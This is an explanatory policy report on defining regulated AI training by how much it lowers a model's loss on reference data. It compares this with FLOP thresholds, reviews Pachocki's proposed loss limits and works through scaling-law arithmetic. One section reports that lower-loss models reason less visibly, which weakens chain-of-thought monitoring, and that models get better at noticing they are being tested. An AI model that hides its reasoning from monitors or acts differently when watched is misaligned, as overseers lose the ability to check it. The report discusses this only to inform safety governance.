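# Defining regulated AI training by how far it lowers a model's loss on reference data

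## Why define regulated training by loss

Several governments attach legal duties to the training of large AI models, and some researchers want a treaty that would stop the largest training runs. Any such rule has to define training. A loss-based definition counts a process as regulated training if it lowers a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting an agreed body of text, by more than an agreed amount. Existing rules instead count the arithmetic operations a developer uses on a model, or describe the kind of computation they cover. The main reason for interest in loss is that better algorithms make the operation count less reliable each year.

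### How a developer makes a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights (legal texts usually call them parameters). The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training changes the weights, while ordinary use of a finished model, such as asking it a question, does not.

The model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries or more. A chatbot writes a reply by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

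A new model starts with pretraining. The developer sets the weights to random values, runs the network over a passage and compares its predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. An algorithm then calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. A cluster of chips repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet a usable assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

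Post-training covers every later change to the weights. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of predicting fixed text, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, writing as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits the RL stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

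### Loss and perplexity

Loss puts a number on how well the model's probabilities fit a text. Take the sentence "She poured the tea into the cup and sat down", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these probabilities to the last four:

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural log |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| sat | 0.10 | 2.303 |
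| down | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The four values in the last column add up to 4.605. Their average, 1.151, is the model's loss on these four tokens. In general, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Researchers call this quantity cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 3.16. So on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among a little over three equally likely words.

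The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The model gave the whole four-word ending a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.01, and minus the log of 0.01 is 4.605, the same as the sum of the four losses. The logarithm also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.1, while letting it fall from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.3.

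Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing, and the example shows why. An ideal encoder spends −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gave probability p, so the four words take about 6.6 bits. With a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, the encoder would need more than 66 bits. That model's loss would be 11.5 and its perplexity 100,000. The loss on real text never reaches zero, since nobody can predict every word a person will write.

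Now suppose an update to the weights raises the probability of "sat" from 0.10 to 0.20 and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss falls from 1.151 to 0.978, a reduction of 0.173. A loss-based definition measures training by reductions like this one.

A loss figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. The same model will score differently on poetry and on computer code, and it will score deceptively well on anything it saw in training, because a network can memorise passages. Researchers therefore measure loss on held-out data, which is text kept out of training. The best-known current example is the series that OpenAI published in November 2026. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as next-token prediction on held-out code. The code comes from OpenAI's own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining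 loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The company ran 13 of its base models on the same fixed set.

### How rules identify training now

Laws have so far relied on a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the multiplications and additions that chips carry out during training. The count is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the hours they ran. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

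Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 53,000 of those chip-weeks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

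People disagree about which computation to count. A recital of the EU Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known link between computation and performance holds for pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that companies building on a model fine-tune it repeatedly, so the total would have to be recalculated each time. The 1% figure is out of date because developers have used far more computation for reinforcement learning since 2024, but recalculating the total would still be difficult.

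The strictest use of FLOP comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI. Its draft treaty, published with a commentary as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, as would all further training of models that predate the treaty. For runs of 10²² FLOP or more, a developer would have to report the run in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in around a week.

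The draft applies these limits to training runs, which it defines by the kind of process rather than by a count. A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. The draft's examples are pretraining, fine-tuning, RL, some kinds of automated search, and self-play. Scher and colleagues made the definition broad because they worry that a narrow wording would push researchers towards new techniques that fall just outside it.

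### What the operation count misses

A count of operations measures the computation used to train a model, but developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computation, through better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2027 would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is about twice what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. To address this, MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms as well as training, and lets a technical body lower the thresholds.

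Lowering the compute thresholds would make the process definition a problem. Read literally, that definition covers a student who adjusts one small model on a laptop. This does no harm under the draft, because the student uses far less than 10²² FLOP. But if training efficiency triples each year, keeping the same limit on capability for four years would mean lowering the threshold for unrestricted training by a factor of 81, to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single A100 can perform that much computation in under five days. Inspectors from two governments would then have to approve a large number of harmless adjustments, or the treaty would have to allow some dangerous runs. Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, warning that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

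The extent of the erosion became clearer in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report of the remarks, adds that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may miss strong models. Hamza Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Kaplan repeated the figure and concluded that progress in algorithms had outpaced the growth in computation.

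The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest models to have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also reports a clarification that the totals include post-training, and therefore reinforcement learning. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and now thinks they took roughly half as many chips. An informed outsider therefore could not estimate training compute, the number the law depends on, to within a factor of two.

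Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that such a threshold could burden smaller companies and give richer laboratories an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), his reason is that he puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher. If some frontier models take 10²⁷ FLOP to train and others well under 10²⁶, no single compute threshold can cover efficient frontier developers and also exempt inefficient small ones.

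Heim and Koessler answered part of this in 2024. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued that compute thresholds might soon become obsolete, and they replied that a threshold need only be a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. FLOP suits that job because it is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. They expected thresholds to become outdated gradually, which would leave regulators time to revise the number. That is a fair defence of a notification rule in a law that a legislature can amend, but it is much weaker for a treaty in which the number itself determines what is forbidden, and which its drafters want to keep in force for decades if necessary.

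### Measuring the result instead

FLOP works as a proxy for danger only through a chain of correlations, which Heim and Koessler describe. More computation tends to give lower loss (a pattern described by scaling laws), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Algorithmic progress breaks the first link, because a better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations. A rule based on loss does not depend on that link. If a developer finds a way to reach today's best loss with a tenth of the computation, the FLOP count drops by 90% but the loss does not change.

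The main argument for using loss, which a commenter called Tenobrus made in reply to OpenAI's publication, is that a measure of compute alone misses gains in efficiency. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus's judgement that perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

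A second advantage bears on the process definition. Whether a given operation "optimizes" a model can be a lawyer's question. Engineers sometimes combine two related models by averaging their weights, for example, which takes almost no arithmetic and involves no gradient or search, yet can yield a better model than either. A rule about results has no need to classify the method. It also leaves out the trivial cases. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer in its house style will barely move the model's loss on general text, and may well raise it. MIRI's draft has to provide special exemptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, whereas a network that steers a car and predicts no text has no loss on a text sample for anyone to measure. (That would be a hole in the rule if the dangerous system also happened to predict no text.)

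However, loss lacks the most convenient property of a FLOP count, which is that developers can calculate it before training starts. They can forecast loss using scaling laws, but they can't measure it until training is under way. Developers check loss throughout a run anyway, so a rule could require them to stop when they reach the limit. Even so, a run's legal status would depend on how it turned out, which is awkward in a prohibition. Mowshowitz raises two further problems. Loss covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", since models also improve through reinforcement learning that hardly affects loss. Scores from different model families are also hard to compare because each family divides text into tokens differently.

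A clause built on this idea might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no law or proposal:

> Training means any process that changes an AI model's weights and, alone or together with earlier such processes, lowers the model's loss on reference data R by more than an amount d since baseline B.

R is the held-out text on which the parties agree to measure loss. OpenAI used its own code, which suits a company tracking its own progress, but a treaty would need text that every party accepts and that no party has trained on.

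B is the starting loss, and a poor choice of B would defeat the clause's purpose. If B were the loss of a model with random weights, a hobbyist's toy model might lower it from 11.5 to about 4, a far bigger fall than any laboratory gets by improving a frontier model. The clause would then cover the toy model but not the frontier update. Setting B at the loss of a named existing model avoids this, but exempts every model that is still worse than that one.

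The amount d separates the changes that matter from those that do not. The words "in total" stop a developer from splitting a large improvement into many small ones. With d at 0.1, two successive updates that each lower the loss by 0.06 are individually below the threshold but together exceed it. MIRI's draft sets its limits run by run, so in principle a developer could split training this way. Choosing d is hard because the pace of progress changes. By the trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures, the loss of the company's successive base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. On that scale, a d of 0.1 would have allowed more than four years of progress at the old pace and allows less than eight months at the new one.

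The clause also needs to specify a fourth element, the body that makes the measurement. That body must be able to run the model on R, which requires access that developers guard closely, whereas a FLOP count requires much less.

No law, treaty draft or published paper appears to define training by how far it lowers a model's loss. The EU counts operations, and MIRI's draft combines a definition of training as a process with limits on operations, though Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do and call computation "an available proxy". They reject limiting abilities directly because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. That objection also applies to loss, though less severely. The closest proposal to a loss-based rule is the "common limits" that Pachocki proposed in November 2026. These would cap the level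 of loss that a laboratory's models may reach, but they don't define which processes count as training.

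## The loss limits proposed in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Such limits require a measure of progress, and on 22 November Pachocki suggested using loss. He asked the leading developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them would go below until they could monitor their models better.

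### Why Pachocki tracks loss

Pachocki tracks loss because he credits pretraining with most of a model's intelligence. Learning to predict the next token can produce intelligence because, once a network has picked up the easy patterns, it can often reduce its error further only by learning something about whatever produced the text. For example, if a passage ends with the answer to a long sum, a network that has only learned what sums look like will spread its probability over many plausible numbers. A network that can add will put nearly all of its probability on the right number and score a lower loss. The same applies to the output of a computer program or the last line of a proof.

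On this view, loss should stay informative when tests of particular skills no longer are. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports Pachocki's example. Today's tests provide almost no information about GPT-2 or GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4, models scored close to full marks on the tests from those models' day. A limit tied to a benchmark would therefore need a new benchmark every few years, whereas a company can measure loss on the same text indefinitely.

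OpenAI's figures cover 13 released base models and one internal model. The notes in the last column come from OpenAI's chart.

| Date | Model | Loss | OpenAI's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | better answers when it thinks first |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
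| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | a practical programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | a cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | solved a Millennium Prize problem |
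| November 2026 | internal model | 0.732 | |

Small differences in loss add up over a text. A loss of 0.986 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.761 means about 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference in total loss is 22.5, so GPT-6.2 Astra would give the passage about six billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

Pachocki links particular loss levels to particular abilities. At GPT-4's level, models began to benefit from chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and this led to the later reasoning models. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came at losses below 0.8. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss near 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared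 one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks that AI research could see a similar burst of results as early as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be and suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet.

This evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. OpenAI matched abilities to levels of loss after the fact, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level. The middle of the table also fits the theory poorly. Loss fell by only 0.025 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 fits worst, with a lower loss than any model OpenAI released in the following eleven months.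 A limit of 0.88 at the start of 2025 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which were much better at hard reasoning problems.

A lower loss may well bring new abilities, but abilities can also grow for years while loss hardly changes. That is tolerable when loss is used to forecast abilities, but much less so when it is used to limit training.

### The limits and their milestone

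Pachocki wants the frontier developers to have shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, challenging the safety arguments made for them, and disclosing what they find, by the time anyone first uses such a model. He also proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Later limits would follow in the same way. He asks for "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

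The milestone concerns monitoring because the present method is becoming less effective. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought for signs of bad intent. On 10 November the company published research showing that models with lower loss are better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The researchers added that loss is an imperfect gauge of how easy a model is to monitor. Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being trained or tested. Falling loss would thus make models more capable while weakening a main check on them. Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

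Pachocki concedes four difficulties, which KIberblick sets out:

- Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's figures cannot stand beside Anthropic's or Google's.
- Loss does not reveal which tasks a model can do. It is useful only to someone who already believes that lower loss brings new abilities.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning raises ability dramatically without lowering loss. (Kaplan reports much the same about RL at Anthropic.)
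- Nobody knows how low loss can go, and close to the floor a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

The last of these makes it hard to choose any number. Suppose a model's loss on OpenAI's code falls from 0.70 to 0.65. If the floor is 0.60, the model has removed half of the loss it could still remove. If the floor is 0.30, it has removed only an eighth. A reduction that looks modest could therefore be a very large improvement or a trivial one, and nobody can tell which in advance.

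Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is his forecast of where new abilities will appear, not the limit itself. He gave an example of a milestone but did not settle on one. 日本時事新聞 adds that he named no penalty for a breach and nobody to check the measurements. When critics raised this, three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company was not making a specific proposal.

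The proposals don't say who would judge whether a company has reached the milestone for continuing, and this matters more than the missing number. Kaplan describes the idea as something that laboratories could do individually, each adopting the limits and committing not to cross them. A company that wanted to continue could then decide for itself that its monitoring was good enough. Pachocki's phrase "industry standard" suggests something firmer, but such a standard needs an outsider who can rule that a company has not reached the milestone.

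### Did the curve really bend?

A limit on loss, or a definition based on it, requires an assumption about how fast loss falls. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the internal model. The slopes are 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it. The later line is 7.1 times steeper, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

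The usual form of such a law shows why. If C is the computation spent on training,

loss(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where L∞ is the floor and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction. Say that part is 0.40 and the fraction is a fifth. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.080, the next by 0.064 and the one after that by 0.051. A company that multiplies its computation by ten at regular intervals should therefore see its curve flatten. For the curve to steepen, the company must add computation faster than before or make better use of it, unless something has changed in the measurement.

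Pachocki attributes most of the speed-up in 2026 to long investment in research and computation, and only part of it to automation. OpenAI's pretraining staff gave a similar account in a report of 18 November. They credited people with every idea they considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed their ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and a few said Codex had supplied a key insight.

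gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, makes the case for a one-off catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, as outsiders widely understood. Then around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, came a model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the stored-up research and then spent computing power that it had been unable to use. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the dates well, and it needs no new force behind AI progress. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help to show how much of the fall came from extra computation. OpenAI has not published that plot.

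If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the rate since February, it would go from the internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the earlier rate, that would take nearly a year and a half. If negotiators set a limit based on the recent rate and that rate turned out to be a catch-up, the limit would start to bind more than a year later than they expected.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises cautions that METR itself has since added. OpenAI's loss has fallen between four and ten times faster since early 2026 than before, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is probably so wide because most of the earlier fall in the table came in a single step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the earlier slope depends heavily on how a fit treats that step. Anthropic published its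 own curve on 4 December, and METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

Two broad measures of ability, METR's own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number, show no matching bend in early 2026. In a research note published on 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from that skill in some years and mostly from lower loss in others, while overall ability rose steadily. METR reviews research notes less thoroughly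 than its reports, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, an abrupt change in loss need not mean an abrupt change in what models can do.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the shape, because every model predicted the same text and each of the last six models in the table improved on the one before. A systematic error is more plausible. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the figures do not correct for that, part of the flat stretch may not be real. A company that put more code into its training data would also lower its loss on code by more than its loss on other text. Anthropic's speed-up, measured on different data, is some reason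 to think that the bend is at least partly real, but the size of the bend is much less certain than its direction.

### The reception

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's article "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped that the field would agree on common limits. Abu-Fadel (2026) cautions in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Altman's praise does not make the proposal company policy. Cotra, speaking for herself, called loss a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI development and hoped that other companies would publish their own loss figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish figures too, even if nobody could yet compare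 them, because the trend in loss across one company's models is informative by itself. Anthropic did so four days later. Kaplan called the article a valuable contribution but wants a limit based on more than loss.

The data got a warmer response than the limits. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a cap on what models may reach would still let companies improve their algorithms. He argued that this knowledge would accumulate during the pause, and a rival state that stole it could end the pause suddenly. He added that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that he would rather cap computing power. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting pretraining alone is not enough, and said he would start by halting all training until the parties had agreed on rules.

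### A limit on the level is not a definition of training

If the developers did agree on a limit of 0.70, each company would know where to stop. A company whose best model has a loss of 0.85 could begin a large run, or merge several models, without notifying anyone until its loss came close to 0.70. This may be enough for a voluntary pledge. Under a treaty that requires permission or inspection, however, inspectors need to identify the covered runs while they are under way, preferably on the first day, and they cannot do that from a limit on the level of loss.

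OpenAI's figures show how the two kinds of rule differ. If the illustrative clause from the previous section set the baseline B at GPT-5.2's 0.888 and the amount d at 0.1, it would not cover the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which at 0.828 is 0.060 below the baseline. It would cover the training of GPT-6 Astra, which is 0.105 below, and of GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model. The limit of 0.70 would not have covered the training of any of these models.

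If B is the same number for every model, however, "more than 0.1 below 0.888" means "below 0.788", so the definition's trigger is also a fixed loss level. The two rules still differ in what they govern. The limit forbids models whose loss is too low, while the definition picks out an activity, to which the treaty can then attach a duty to notify, to admit inspectors or to ask permission. The definition therefore raises questions that the limit does not. Developers usually start a new base model from random weights, so is the run regulated from its first step or only once the loss passes 0.788? If one company releases a model at 0.79 and another continues training it to 0.78, which of them counts as having trained it? Neither question matters under a limit of 0.70, because neither company's model has come near it.

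A loss-based definition, like a loss limit, doesn't need to classify training techniques. But it also shares the largest gap in Pachocki's limits, which Stein-Perlman raised by asking whether OpenAI means to allow all post-training. A developer could stop pretraining just short of 0.70 and then apply as much RL as it wished.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap on loss would leave unregulated. Among open-weight reasoning models (those whose weights anyone can download) with base models of the same loss, he found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or mixed pretraining data. If it carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve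 the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, particularly once a cap had made post-training and longer reasoning the only ways left to improve. Companies would then spend much more on both, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

MIRI's process definition does not have this gap, since RL plainly optimises a model's parameters. It also covers harmless cases, so the draft needs tiers based on computation. A treaty could set tiers by loss as well, requiring developers to register once a model's loss falls by a certain amount and prohibiting training that takes the loss below a lower level. Pachocki's limits would supply only the prohibition.

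## How the reduction would be counted

Under the illustrative clause, training becomes regulated once it has lowered a model's loss by more than d "in total". Its drafters can easily settle how to add up the separate reductions, but they also have to decide where to start counting, which is hard.

### Adding up the updates

Let L(t) be the model's loss on the reference data after update number t, and L(0) its loss before the first update. Update t lowers the loss by L(t−1) − L(t), which is a negative number if the update made the model worse. Over T updates the reductions add up to

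[L(0) − L(1)] + [L(1) − L(2)] + … + [L(T−1) − L(T)] = L(0) − L(T).

When the successive reductions are added together, every loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If a model's loss goes from 0.900 to 0.870, back up to 0.885 and then down to 0.840, the reductions are 0.030, −0.015 and 0.045. They add up to 0.060, which is 0.900 − 0.840.

An inspector therefore needs only the model's loss before and after training, with no record of what happened in between. A developer can't lower the count by handing a half-trained model to another company, because the reductions from each stage add up to the same total. The intermediate losses cancel only if every measurement uses the same text. If the parties replace the reference data halfway, they must measure the starting model again on the new text.

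This total can miss a model that passed the threshold earlier in training. Suppose a developer lowers a model's loss by 0.12 and then fine-tunes it into a chat assistant, which raises its loss on general text by 0.05. The total is 0.07, so the clause does not apply if d is 0.1, even though the developer still has a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

Counting only the falls in loss would make the total depend on noise and on how often the model is tested. Suppose training has stalled at a loss of about 0.800, and each check scatters around that value with a standard deviation of 0.002 because the latest batches of data shifted the weights slightly. Half the checks will come out lower than the one before. With rises counted as zero, the average fall per check is 0.002/√π, or about 0.0011, so the falls add up to 0.1 after about 90 checks and to 1.1 after 1,000. A company whose model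 had stopped improving would break the limit if it tested the model every hour but not if it tested once a month.

The reduction is better counted as L(0) minus the lowest loss measured at any check. This gives the chat assistant's developer the correct total of 0.12. Noise will make the lowest of 1,000 checks about 0.0065 too low, but that error barely grows with further checks. The treaty would have to say how often developers must check and require them to check every saved copy of the weights. Otherwise, a developer could avoid measuring the model at its best.

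### Why a student outranks a laboratory

An untrained model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8. A student who trains a small model to a loss of 4 has reduced the loss by 6.8. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it credits with solving a Millennium Prize problem. If regulators counted the total reduction in loss, the student would have done about 45 times as much training as OpenAI did in those three and a half years.

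Researchers and hobbyists compete to train a model of 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes an entry in which three students in a Yale class trained the model in 81.2 seconds on eight H100 chips. The run used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a fifteen-thousandth of what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone use without permission, yet it cut the loss by 7.5. The competition's web text is not OpenAI's code, so the two losses are not strictly comparable, but no choice of text would close a gap that large.

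Early reductions in loss take little compute because the model is learning which tokens are common and which usually follow which. Later reductions depend on rarer and subtler patterns and take far more.

### What the same cut costs at two points

The best-known formula for this cost comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted the final losses with

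loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training. (B here is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the clause's baseline.) The computation is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

The constants in the 2022 paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed, and that printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 had made matters worse. The old constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per weight.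 The new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla, the model it built on these results. The corrected formula is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

It gives these values at 20 tokens per weight. The last column shows the total FLOP needed to reach a loss 0.05 lower, as a multiple of the FLOP already used.

| Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Loss | FLOP for a loss 0.05 lower |
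|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.44 | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 1.5 times |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 2.6 times |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 12.5 times |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 17,000 times |

Lowering the loss by 0.05 takes another 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the model with a billion weights, which a single A100 can do in a little over two days. The same reduction takes another 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model with 100 billion weights, about 230,000 times as much. A definition should therefore not treat the two reductions as equal amounts of training.

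The table is historical because it holds training methods at their 2022 level, and developers now get much of their improvement from better methods. Its last two rows also go beyond the largest models in the data. The general shape is fairly secure, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the constants hardly change under three different interpretations of how many weights the original models had.

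The formula's exact numbers are less reliable. On DeepMind's own data, generic curve-fitting methods predict held-out runs better than the formula does, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta fitted the formula to the smaller models in two large sets of training runs, then used it to predict the loss of much larger ones. The predictions were off by 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other. At a loss of 2, those errors are 0.05 and 0.10, at least as large as the cut in the table. The Meta team's version of the formula raises the sum of the two terms to an extra power, because the gains from model size and data reinforce each other. It reduced the 5.2% error to 0.7%, but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%.

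### Choosing the starting point

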